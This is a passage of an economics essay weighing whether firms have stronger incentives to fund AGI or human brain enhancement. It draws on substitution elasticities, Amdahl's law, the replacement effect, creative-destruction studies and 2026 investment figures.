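They argue more broadly that inventions arrive in roughly the same order whatever people choose, because each depends on earlier ones and somebody will build anything that offers a big enough advantage. As evidence, they cite discoveries made independently, such as the process for smelting aluminium that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found in 1886. Isolated societies also developed many of the same technologies. In 1519 the Spanish found the Aztecs using irrigation, currency and street grids.

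These examples make it plausible that if one company declined to build AGI, another would try. They are weaker evidence about whether AGI would come before better brains. If two inventors discover the same process for making aluminium in the same year, that doesn't show whether aluminium had to come before some unrelated technology.

Human cloning seems to be an exception to Barnett and colleagues' rule, since nobody has developed it although it has been feasible for about a generation. They argue that there has been little pressure to develop cloning because it would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. By the same reasoning, genetic enhancement of embryos would attract much less competitive pressure than AI, even if it eventually worked very well. They list the ability to raise our own cognition among the possible benefits of full automation,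 so better brains would come after the machines. Yudkowsky's analogy has the same order, with the 747 built first and then used to upgrade the bird.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in this forecast. Its *How to fully automate software engineering* says the company's immediate goal is to relieve a shortage of realistic reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where AI models practise tasks. AI companies have more reason to buy these environments if they expect full automation.

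Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues in his Cosmos Institute reply, *Technocalvinism*, that Barnett and colleagues treat human choices as if they were already fixed. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, not even on wheelbarrows, which need no animals. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. OpenAI, too, started as a non-profit, with money from wealthy donors who weren't seeking a return.

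He also calls the theory unfalsifiable. If a society fails to develop some technology, a defender can always say that the technology offered no decisive advantage, or that it will be developed later. This is a fair objection to the claim that the whole order of invention is fixed, but a weaker one to the claim about incentives. The Moon landing, another of his examples, happened because a government decided to spend heavily on something that ordinary economic incentives would not have produced. Such a decision can change which technology comes first, but it doesn't show what firms would have funded on their own.

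Drago's argument about profit is that people whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them competitive, and that sellers could improve those tools quickly because they would have so many customers. He also says that assistance was more useful than automation when he wrote, partly because AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, were still poor. Better agents would weaken that advantage. He admits that the market depends on ordinary people having money to spend. If automation takes enough of their wages first, the companies selling tools will lose their customers.

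Workshop Labs is developing AI models for individual users, so Drago also has something to sell. He defends software assistance, and says in a footnote that the case for enhancing brains and bodies isn't his to make. Supporters of brain enhancement could still use his example of renewable energy, but they would need to find governments or donors willing to pay through the decades before an enhanced child starts work.

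## The case that AI and better brains are complements

AI and better brains might be complements, like printers and ink, so that more of one raises the value of the other. A firm could then have good reason to fund both, whereas in the arguments so far the two compete for the same money.

The pill that makes engineers 2% more productive lost most of its value when machines cut the price of an engineer's work, but it would gain value if machines raised that price. This could happen if machines wrote nearly all the code and every project ran short of engineers who could judge what to write. If an engineer's work then sold for $400,000 a year instead of $100,000, the pill would be worth four times as much as it was at first.

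### How easily machines can replace people

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of the two inputs they use when the ratio of the inputs' prices changes by 1%. If the elasticity is 2 and machine thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to human thinking, buyers will use about 2% more machine thinking for each unit of human thinking.

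A standard formula for output, Y, is

Y = (aH^r + bM^r)^(1/r)

where H is the amount of human cognition, M is the amount of machine cognition, and a and b are weights. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). If r is 1, the elasticity is infinite and the formula becomes Y = aH + bM, so a firm can always swap people for machines at the same rate. If r is below zero, the elasticity is below 1, and no quantity of machines can fully make up for a shortage of people.

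Suppose a and b are both 0.5, and a firm has 100 units of human cognition. The table shows the firm's output as it adds machines, and how much one more unit of human cognition would raise that output.

| Machine cognition | Output if r = −1 | Added by one more human unit if r = −1 | Output if r = 1 | Added by one more human unit if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 182 | 1.65 | 550 | 0.50 |
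| 10,000 | 198 | 1.96 | 5,050 | 0.50 |

When r is −1, a hundredfold rise in machine cognition makes an extra unit of human cognition almost four times as valuable. Output only doubles, and it can't exceed 200 unless the firm gets more human cognition. When r is 1, output rises about fiftyfold and an extra unit of human cognition adds as much as before, though nobody would pay more for it than for a machine that adds the same amount.

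Values of r between zero and 1 complicate the complements argument. If r is 0.5 and the firm has 10,000 units of machine cognition, one more human unit adds 2.74 units of output, more than when r is −1. By the simple definition, people and machines are still complements. But increasing human cognition by 10% would add about 27 units of output, while increasing machine cognition by 10% would add about 274. When r is −1, those figures are about 20 and 0.2. So a firm can't conclude that it should invest in better brains just because machines make brains more valuable. It also has to compare what it would gain from improving each one next.

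### Which input researchers would improve

In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu set out a framework for predicting which inputs new technology will favour. The price effect draws innovation towards scarce inputs, because the goods they produce sell for more, while the market-size effect draws it towards abundant inputs, because an invention that works with them has more users. In a town with one surgeon and a thousand cooks, an inventor might design a better scalpel because operations are expensive, or a better frying pan because so many cooks could use one.

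When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the price effect outweighs the market-size effect and research goes to the scarcer input. Above 1, the reverse is true. In the formula above, with equal weights, a small percentage improvement in human cognition is worth (H/M)^r times as much as the same percentage improvement in machine cognition. If machine cognition is 100 times as abundant as human cognition, the human improvement is worth 100 times as much as the machine improvement when r is −1, a tenth as much when r is 0.5, and a hundredth as much when r is 1.

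In his lecture slides *Directed Technological Change* (2016), Acemoglu says that the market-size effect will often be stronger than the price effect. That would discourage investment in better brains, because machine cognition is the input that companies can expand quickly.

The slides also show that, under fairly general conditions, when an input becomes relatively more abundant, the resulting innovation raises that input's value relative to the other, whichever effect is stronger. This can happen even when researchers work on improving the scarce input. Suppose r is −1, the firm has 10,000 units of machine cognition, and a treatment doubles what each person can do. An hour of human work becomes nearly twice as valuable, but a unit of machine cognition becomes nearly four times as valuable. An AI company with plenty of computing power might therefore want to pay for brain research, which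 may be why OpenAI invested in Merge Labs.

These figures cover only the reward for an improvement, and a firm also has to consider the cost. If making people 10% more capable costs 1,000 times as much as making machines 10% more capable, a reward 100 times as large isn't enough. The formula also applies however people become more capable. An AI model that summarises contracts for a lawyer could increase H just as a drug could, and firms can already buy such a model.

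AI could also reduce the cost of improving brains. Shulman thought advanced AGI could quickly develop technologies such as whole brain emulation. Progress in AI would then raise the return on brain research, as supporters of the complements view expect, but most of the improvements to brains would come after AGI. He also thought that a person combined with a fast-improving AI would basically become an AI system.

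### When people are the slowest part of the job

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and is named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, describes how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* illustrates it with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Buying pre-cut vegetables reduces the preparation to one minute, but dinner still takes 46 minutes, down from 60.

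If people do a fraction p of a job, measured by its original time, and machines do the rest s times faster than before, then

speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and people must do two of them. If machines do the other eight hours of work ten times faster, the job takes 2.8 hours, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. If they do it 100 times faster, the job takes about 2.1 hours. Even infinitely fast machines would leave the two human hours, so they can't make the job more than five times faster.

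This makes faster people much more valuable. Doubling people's speed cuts the job from ten hours to nine before the machines arrive, and from two hours to one with infinitely fast machines.

But the firm would gain even more by removing people from the job. If machines could do all of it 100 times faster, it would take six minutes, compared with about an hour and five minutes if people still did their part at double speed. In an online debate about pairing human researchers with AI models, one commenter used Amdahl's law to argue that AI agents would be more effective alone. The commenter would have been very surprised if pairing raised the rate of research by even 50%. Another participant wanted to build tools that kept people involved for as long as possible, but agreed that AI alone would eventually be more effective.

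The six-minute version is better only if the work is good enough. If people spend the two hours catching mistakes that would cost a client millions, the firm may happily wait.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size, but firms often respond to faster machines by attempting bigger jobs. A scientist who spends two hours choosing a question could have machines run a hundred times as many analyses, instead of finishing the original set sooner. Her two hours would then direct far more work, so a better choice of question would be worth more. This is probably the best argument that human judgement will remain a complement to AI, but it depends on machines not learning to choose the questions too.

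### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that using AI to augment people creates more value than using it to replace them, but that the incentives to replace them are excessive. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by whether they can imitate a human. Brynjolfsson worries that as machines get better at replacing workers, workers will lose the economic and political power they would need to change their situation.

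He uses "augmentation" to mean software assistance and other tools. His examples include a worker with a bulldozer and a pilot with a jet engine, and none of them involves changing anyone's brain.

Brynjolfsson imagines that engineers in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, including weaving tunics and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their living standards and health would have been far below ours. Most of the value created since then came from new goods and services rather than cheaper versions of old ones. He adds that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

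This is a good argument against machines that only copy existing jobs, but a weaker one against AGI, because a machine that could do nearly all cognitive work could also invent new products. If the ancient Greeks' machines had been able to discover antibiotics, the Greeks would have been much better off.

He gives several reasons why incentives lean towards replacement:

- Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know that the task is possible and useful.
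- A manager can swap a machine into a familiar task and easily measure the saving, while a new way of working means reorganising the business.
- Labour is the biggest cost in almost every company's budget, and many investors prefer businesses that can grow without hiring.
- The United States taxes labour more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

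He also notes that companies may need to spend nine dollars on intangible human capital for every dollar they spend on machine learning. That suggests people and machines are strong complements while a company is adopting the technology. But a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor, so it may invest too little in training that would be worthwhile overall.

Brynjolfsson's argument therefore gives more reason to recommend AI that complements people than to predict that firms will build it. If he is right, society would gain more from helping people than from replacing them, but firms would often replace them anyway. His historical evidence concerns the total value of new technologies, not whether the companies that made the tools earned more than they would have by automating the work.

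Erik Brynjolfsson thought automating whole jobs would be extremely difficult. He cited his 2018 study with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, which found no occupation, among the 950 it examined, in which machine learning could do every task. AI can do far more of those tasks today, and it can replace some workers without doing a whole job. If AI does half of each bookkeeper's work and the amount of bookkeeping stays the same, a company can employ half as many bookkeepers.

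It can also be unclear whether a technology augments people or replaces them. Accounting software replaces a bookkeeper, but it assists a shop owner who could never afford to hire one.

### Whether people have become the bottleneck

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also expect people to be the limit on what AI can add to the economy, but they disagree with economists who treat human judgement as the essential complement to AI. They think AI agents are acquiring that judgement, and that people's capacity to check the agents' work will be scarce instead. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, while checking the results still takes human time and experience. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short bursts of code, which people can check in seconds.

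They call for investment in human augmentation for this reason, but they list it alongside upskilling and AI-driven practice, so they may mean training more than drugs or implants. They also predict that companies will profit from using unchecked work, because the company keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. In their model, a shortage of checkers makes better checkers more valuable but also gives firms a stronger reason to skip the checks.

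Software development is a good test of this prediction, because programmers use AI heavily and keep detailed records. Many of them complain about reviewing its output. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) lists online posts on the subject, including one titled "AI Hasn't Made Developers Faster, It's Made Their Review Queues Longer!" Another describes a system in which one AI model writes the code and a different one reviews it.

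*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

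The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output when they started using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%.

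Code review did become a bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to completion, after adjusting for size, author and month.

The company dealt with this mostly by using less human review per change:

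| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, an AI coding tool, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The company faced a shortage of human attention, which should make better brains more valuable, but it responded largely by buying more AI.

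The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, so reducing human review caused no obvious, immediate drop in quality. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a weak indicator of how easy the code will be to maintain. If serious problems appear later, the company may decide that human review is more valuable than it had thought, and hire more reviewers or pay for ways to make them better.

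These results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use. Its developers also chose when to start using the tools, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. The results might have been very different a year earlier or with older code. He and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Becker, Rush and colleagues in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. At this company, the gains in older code were small and statistically uncertain.

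The company responded so quickly that it would be hard to sell brain enhancement to its reviewers. Automated review overtook human review within months of the new target, sooner than anyone could develop and test a new drug. Faster thinking might not solve the whole problem either, since good reviewers also need knowledge that comes from experience, such as why a colleague wrote a piece of code a certain way ten years ago.

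## Whether firms prefer to improve what they already sell

The five-step argument for better brains includes the claim that returns are usually highest on improving things that already exist. Whether that is true depends partly on who is investing, because a firm with a product to protect has different reasons to innovate than a firm without one.

Suppose an incumbent's product will earn it $60 million and a new product would earn $100 million, both as present values. If the incumbent launches the new product, its customers will stop buying the old one. An entrant, meaning a firm new to the market, has no old product to lose. Their gains from launching are:

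- incumbent: $100 million − $60 million = $40 million
- entrant: $100 million − $0 = $100 million

Suppose a new product would earn $100 million before development costs of $50 million. An entrant would make $50 million by developing it. An incumbent would lose $10 million if the product replaced one that already earned it $60 million, so it has less incentive to develop the product. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962. Economists call it the replacement effect, because the incumbent would mostly be replacing profits it already had.

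The entrant earns the full $100 million only if the new product is so much better that the old one can no longer compete. If it is only slightly better, the incumbent can cut the old product's price and keep many of its customers. Entrants therefore have the most to gain from large improvements, while incumbents are better placed to make small ones.

So the replacement effect gives a company a reason to refine what it sells, but it doesn't make refinement the best investment. In the example, the incumbent turns down a project that would be very profitable for somebody else.

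### When an entrant is coming anyway

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that an incumbent can't always keep its $60 million by doing nothing. Suppose an entrant will launch the new product if the incumbent doesn't, and that competition between the old product and the new one would leave each firm with $30 million. The amounts at stake are now:

- incumbent: $100 million − $30 million = $70 million
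- entrant: $30 million − $0 = $30 million

The incumbent should now pay the $50 million to develop the new product, because it would be $20 million better off than if it let the entrant in. The threat of entry alone has reversed its decision. More generally, the incumbent has more at stake than the entrant whenever one firm would earn more alone than two competing firms would earn together. Here one firm would earn $100 million, and two would earn $60 million together.

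But an entrant with only $30 million to gain wouldn't spend $50 million on development either. The incumbent therefore has little to fear unless the entrant can develop the product for less, expects to win more of the market, or has a backer who doesn't insist on a profit.

Other economists soon found that the result was sensitive to its assumptions. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that it depends on firms being unable to sell patents. If they can, an entrant that can develop the technology more efficiently than the incumbent always wins the race. One firm still ends up with the whole market, but it could be the incumbent or the entrant.

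Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, also consider an entrant that can sell its invention. Since one firm earns more than two competitors would together, they expect a successful entrant to license its technology to the incumbent or let the incumbent buy it. In the example, a sale would preserve $40 million of profit that competition would eliminate, and the two firms could share that money. A start-up can therefore make money from a radical product without selling it to the public, whether the product is a brain implant or an AI model.

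Uncertainty can also restore the replacement effect. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that when nobody knows whose research will succeed, the incumbent invests less than its challenger and usually loses the race. This is partly because the incumbent gains less on average from winning, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the new product would take the whole market, and the entrant has a 50% chance of inventing it. If the entrant would have succeeded, the incumbent's own invention saves it from earning nothing, so it gains $100 million. If the entrant would have failed, the incumbent gains only $40 million over what it already earns. Its average gain is $70 million, while an entrant that invents the product first always gains $100 million.

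On the other hand, Etro argues in *Innovation by Leaders* that if anyone can join the race, the replacement effect disappears and the incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider. Roughly, so many outsiders are trying to replace the old product that the incumbent expects to lose the $60 million in profits soon whatever it does, so that loss no longer counts as a cost of launching something better. In Etro's model, market leaders also choose more radical innovations when they can decide how large an innovation to attempt.

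*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of this debate, finds that competition generally increases firms' incentive to innovate when innovators get exclusive rights and reduces it when they don't. Gilbert notes important exceptions and finds only some support for the theory in empirical studies. Theory alone can't establish that incumbents, let alone firms in general, prefer to improve what they already sell.

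### How much growth comes from improving existing products

The best evidence for the premise is probably a study of where American economic growth comes from. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, used census records on private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013. They divided innovation into three kinds:

- Own-product improvement, where a firm improves something it already sells. Their 2017 slides give the example of a new iPhone replacing an older one.
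- Creative destruction, where a firm takes over a market by improving on another firm's product, as Apple did to BlackBerry and Nokia.
- New varieties, where a firm creates a product that doesn't replace an existing one.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues inferred who improved which product from changes in employment, because the records don't list it. In their model, a firm grows a little when it improves its own product, but it can grow enormously when it captures another firm's product, and the other firm shrinks or closes. If this creative destruction caused most growth, the records should show more dramatic rises and falls in employment than they do.

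For 1983–1993, they estimated that over a typical five-year period the existing owner improved about 69% of products, another established firm improved 9%, and an entrant improved 22%. The average improvement was about 7.5%. Multiplying the figures gives a good idea of how the calculation works:

- own-product improvement: 69% × 7.5% = 5.2% over five years, or about 1% a year
- creative destruction: 31% × 7.5% = 2.3% over five years, or just under 0.5% a year

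The table gives each kind's share of productivity growth, from the 2018 version of their working paper.

| Source of growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-product improvement | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Creative destruction | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| New varieties | 13% | 9% | 5% |

Incumbents (here, firms at least five years old) contributed between 68% and 79% of growth, partly because they also sometimes displace each other's products. Entrants matter more for jobs than for productivity. When the calculation used yearly data, firms less than a year old created 31% of new jobs in 2003–2013 but contributed only 9% of growth.

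These shares change a lot depending on how one measures innovation. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues used manufacturers' productivity instead of their employment, creative destruction rose to 49% of growth in 2003–2013 and own-product improvement fell to 41%. With yearly employment data, creative destruction fell to 11% and own-product improvement rose to 83%. They call their conclusions tentative, partly because the results depend on the model. For example, the model treats changes in a firm's employment relative to its industry as results of innovation, but a firm can also shrink because its owner dies or a bank refuses it a loan.

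Information technology is the most relevant industry to compare with AI. Its productivity grew by 11.8% a year in 1983–1993, 26.4% in 1993–2003 and 10.0% in 2003–2013. Creative destruction's share of that growth rose from 17% to 36% and then fell to 15%. So firms displaced each other more when the industry was advancing fastest, although own-product improvement still accounted for 61% of growth in that period. Garcia-Macia and colleagues are cautious about this result too, because employment may be an especially poor guide to productivity in such a fast-growing industry.

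Even if the study's findings are correct, they support a weaker claim than the brain argument needs. An "own-product improvement" is any improvement a firm makes to something it already sells, whether it is a small change or a new basic design. A car company that replaces its petrol model with an electric one is improving its own product, though the change is radical. A new restaurant can take customers from an old one with only a slightly better menu. Improvements in the model also have the same average size by assumption, whether a firm makes them to its own product or to a rival's, so the results can't show which kind produces bigger changes.

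An innovation's contribution to growth also doesn't measure how profitable it is. An entrant that displaces an incumbent collects the value of its improvement and takes some of the incumbent's profits, which economists call business stealing. In the first example, the entrant makes $100 million, but $60 million of that comes at the incumbent's expense. Creative destruction could therefore be very attractive to investors even if it contributes only a quarter of economic growth.

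Jo and Kim (2026), by contrast, argue that creative destruction contributes more to growth than own-product improvement does, so a shift towards own-product improvement reduces growth. Their model distinguishes firms that improve their own products from firms that learn other companies' technologies and expand into new markets.

### Why hard-disk makers were late

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, makers of hard-disk drives went through five product generations, with disks of 14, 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches. For each smaller size, a firm had to design a new layout of parts, build new assembly lines and learn to mass-produce the drives reliably. Only about half of the firms that sold one generation ever sold the next, and those that did were about two years behind new entrants, according to a 2013 draft by Igami.

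Firms might be late because they don't want to undermine their existing sales, because they are worse at developing new products, or because they don't expect anyone to overtake them. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to separate these explanations using records of disk-drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998. The method has several steps:

1. Estimate how readily customers would substitute new drives for old ones, which determines how many of its own sales an incumbent would lose.
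2. Estimate each firm's profit from making old drives, new drives or both, for any number of competitors.
3. Find the development costs that would best explain when firms actually entered, left or switched to the new drive, assuming they planned ahead and anticipated their rivals' decisions.
4. Simulate the industry again with firms ignoring one of their incentives, and see how much the gap between incumbents and entrants changes.

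Igami concluded that the loss of existing sales explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and entrants. The incumbents held back even though they had a strong incentive to move before their rivals, as Gilbert and Newbery would predict, and could develop new drives much more cheaply than entrants could. Their slowness may therefore reflect a fairly sensible reluctance to compete with themselves rather than the sluggishness of a big organisation.

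The estimate depends on how well the model describes the firms' decisions. For example, the model assumes that firms were farsighted, so if managers failed to see the new drives coming, their poor judgement could look like a rational wish to protect old sales. Even an exact estimate would apply only to one industry, where products changed unusually often.

### How small changes defeated the leaders in chip-making equipment

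The incumbents that Henderson and Clark studied usually did try to make the next product. They sold photolithographic aligners, which print circuits on silicon wafers. An aligner positions a patterned mask over the wafer and shines light through the gaps onto a light-sensitive coating.

They collected data on the cost and sales of every project to develop an aligner between 1962 and 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people. The machine's overall design had changed four times. Each time, the main technologies stayed much the same, and an entrant became the new leader. The table gives each leader's share of its generation's total sales up to 1986, and the previous generation's leader's share of those same sales.

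| Generation of aligner | Leading seller | Share of the generation's sales | Share of the previous leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | none listed for Cobilt |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 21% for Canon |
| First stepper | GCA | 55% | 10% for Perkin-Elmer |
| Second stepper | Nikon | 70% | 12% for GCA |

The second stepper was still new in 1986, so these figures probably understate how well it would eventually do, but they leave little doubt about who was ahead.

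The change from contact aligners to proximity aligners looked particularly minor. In a contact aligner, the mask touches the wafer while the light is on, which can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner avoids this by leaving a small gap between them. Kasper Instruments, which had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973, introduced the first contact aligner that could also work with a gap. Nearly half of the aligners it sold from 1974 onwards had this feature, but customers rarely used it. Canon's proximity aligner became the popular one, and Kasper left the industry in 1981.

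The difficulty came from a mechanism that Kasper already knew how to make. In a contact aligner, this mechanism only separates the mask from the wafer while the operator lines them up, so it doesn't need to be very accurate. In a proximity aligner, it has to hold a precise, even gap while the light is on, and its performance depends on many other parts of the machine. Henderson and Clark call this an architectural innovation, because the parts are familiar but the connections between them change.

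"Architectural Innovation", a 1990 paper by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, argues that established firms struggle with innovations that change how a product's parts fit together, because knowledge of the old arrangement gets built into the organisation. Engineers get used to talking to certain colleagues about certain problems, and they stop noticing the assumptions behind those habits. One carmaker used its usual methods to design an engine hood in a new, thinner steel, and the hood vibrated along with the engine. Those methods had worked well for ordinary steel, although nobody knew quite why.

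Xerox had similar trouble with small copiers. It had invented the main technologies, but took almost eight years to bring out a competitive machine and lost half its market share during that time. The American electronics company RCA built a prototype portable transistor radio in the 1950s but saw little reason to pursue it. Sony then entered the American radio market with technology licensed from RCA.

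RCA may have had too little incentive to build the radio, whereas Kasper invested in the right product but built it badly. A company can therefore have good reasons to improve what it sells and still fail at an improvement that looks incremental. Improving an existing intelligence is likewise not necessarily the safer investment, because scientists don't understand many of the brain's connections and have no record of past designs to learn from.

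Clayton Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma* made the hard-disk industry famous. According to Garcia-Macia and colleagues, Christensen argued from case studies that innovation is mostly creative destruction and almost always comes from new firms. They object that his cases may not be representative of the wider economy. Disk drives and aligners may also be unrepresentative, since Igami chose disk drives as the classic case of creative destruction, and Henderson and Clark chose aligners partly because the industry offered several examples of established firms in trouble. We can use these industries to help explain why incumbents lose, but not to estimate how often they do.

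### Common changes and large changes

Most innovation could be incremental even if the most important innovations are radical. Suppose investors fund 100 projects at $1 million each. Ninety-five are refinements that each return $1.2 million. The other five are radical projects, four of which return nothing while one returns $40 million. The refinements make a total profit of $19 million on $95 million invested, and the radical projects make $35 million on $5 million. Someone who counted projects would conclude that investors succeed by funding small improvements, even though most of the profit came from a single radical project.

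These figures are invented, and radical projects don't always do better. If the single success returned $4 million instead of $40 million, the five radical projects would lose $1 million in total. An investor can't work out what the next dollar will earn from the number of incremental innovations or their total contribution to growth.

Many incremental changes can also add up to a radical result. The first aligners could print features 15 to 20 microns across, and by 1990 some machines could print features smaller than half a micron, at least thirty times finer. The industry achieved this by constantly improving lights, lenses and alignment systems, as well as through the four changes in overall design. Researchers had also built machines that used X-rays or beams of ions or electrons instead of visible light, but Henderson and Clark found that chip makers hadn't widely adopted them for full-scale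 production. So it was sensible to keep improving ordinary optics for decades, even though the alternatives used more exotic physics.

The best version of the claim that firms should build on what exists supports investing in an old technology for as long as the next improvement is worth more than it costs. It therefore matters which old technologies firms can improve.

### Which path is incremental

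No firm owns or sells the human brain, so none has the engineers, factories or customers that firms have when they improve an existing product. Employers come closest, because they pay for the use of people's brains, but an employee whose brain has improved can leave for a competitor.

A firm's research costs depend on how close a project is to the firm's existing products and knowledge. The fourth step in the argument for better brains, that improving the brain is incremental and building AGI is radical, is instead based on how close each result is to an ordinary brain. It makes sense as a comparison of the two kinds of intelligence, because a slightly better brain is much more like an ordinary brain than an AGI is.

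Some firms do have products that they could extend towards brain enhancement:

- A fertility clinic that already tests embryos for disease could offer a genetic score for intelligence too.
- A drug company that makes a stimulant could develop a version with fewer side effects for healthy people.
- A company that makes implants for paralysed patients could add features that other customers might want.

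Improving a test, a drug or an implant would be incremental for a company if it used the same staff and equipment and sold to the same customers. But the company would be improving its own product, and how well the brain already works doesn't give it a head start in making that product.

Biological augmentation also hasn't settled on a standard approach. Henderson and Clark write that a new industry usually experiments before adopting what they call a dominant design. Early carmakers tried petrol, steam and electric engines. Once they had settled on petrol, they no longer had to reconsider the type of engine for every new model and could concentrate on improving petrol engines. Investors in augmentation still have to choose between genes, drugs and implants, and an advance in one may do little for the others.

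AI companies are much more like the later carmakers. Most leading language models are based on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Companies sell access to these models and release new versions every few months. For example, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and released Fable 5.1 on 1 September (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*, 2026).

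A data centre that runs an AI company's current model can also run its replacement, so a better model can increase the return on buildings and chips the company has already bought. This gives the company another reason to pay for improvements. It also has customers who are used to paying for AI and whose use shows where the current model fails. A start-up selling brain enhancement to healthy people would have to find its customers from scratch.

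Competition weakens the replacement effect, which in theory discourages AI companies from launching new models that would take customers from their old ones. Rivals will soon make the old models obsolete anyway. Suppose a company's old model would earn another $60 million without competition, but only $10 million once rivals release something better. If a new model would earn $100 million, launching it gains the company $90 million with competition, compared with $40 million without it. Etro described a similar situation, in which the leader has little to protect by not innovating.

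For these reasons, better AI models are the more incremental investment for firms that already sell them, but it doesn't follow that AGI is incremental too. Companies may never find it worthwhile to go beyond narrower tools. AGI could also require a different design from today's models, or a new arrangement of familiar parts. If so, today's leading AI companies might repeat Kasper's mistake and lose to an entrant that understands the new design better.

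### Where the money was going in 2026

Investors in 2026 were spending far more on AI than on companies trying to connect to brains or select and edit embryos. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four biggest spenders among American technology companies, planned capital spending of about $725 billion for the year, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion, as Fortune reported in July, and Alphabet raised its to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE.

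The two best-known independent AI laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also selling a great deal. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) both relied on unnamed sources, so their figures are uncertain. The figures are also annual rates, which estimate what a company would earn in a year at its recent pace.

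The companies working on brains and embryos are private and announce their funding irregularly. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, announced $650 million in June 2025, and Merge Labs raised about $250 million in January 2026. Preventive, a start-up researching embryo editing to prevent disease, announced $30 million in October 2025. Nucleus Genomics, which sells genetic analysis of embryos and genetic tests for adults, announced $14 million in January 2025.

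| Company or group | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | about $725 billion | planned capital spending, 2026 |
| OpenAI | nearly $70 billion | annual rate of revenue, September 2026 |
| Anthropic | more than $65 billion | annual rate of revenue, July 2026 |
| Neuralink (brain implants) | $650 million | funding round, June 2025 |
| Merge Labs (brain-computer interfaces) | about $250 million | funding round, January 2026 |
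| Preventive (embryo editing) | $30 million | funding announced October 2025 |
| Nucleus Genomics (embryo screening) | $14 million | funding round, January 2025 |

The four brain and embryo companies raised about $944 million in these rounds. At $725 billion a year, the four technology companies spend that much in about half a day.

The comparison is rough because a funding round may pay for several years of work, while capital spending is annual and revenue isn't investment. The $725 billion also pays for ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. On the brain side, the table leaves out earlier funding rounds, smaller companies, drug makers' research and government spending on neuroscience. But even if investors were putting ten times as much into brain and embryo companies as these rounds suggest, the total would be only 1.3% of the technology companies' planned spending.

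Most of the money on either side also does not go directly towards building AGI or augmenting human brains. Much of the AI spending will serve customers who want help with writing or programming, and would be worthwhile for the companies involved even if AGI never arrived. Companies making brain implants are mostly pursuing medical uses first. The table is still good evidence about which of the two industries investors currently expect to grow.

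Their expectations may be wrong. Telephone companies spent heavily on fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and several went bankrupt when demand grew more slowly than they expected. Revenue is somewhat better evidence than capital spending because customers have paid for something, but it doesn't show whether a company will make a profit after paying for its computers.

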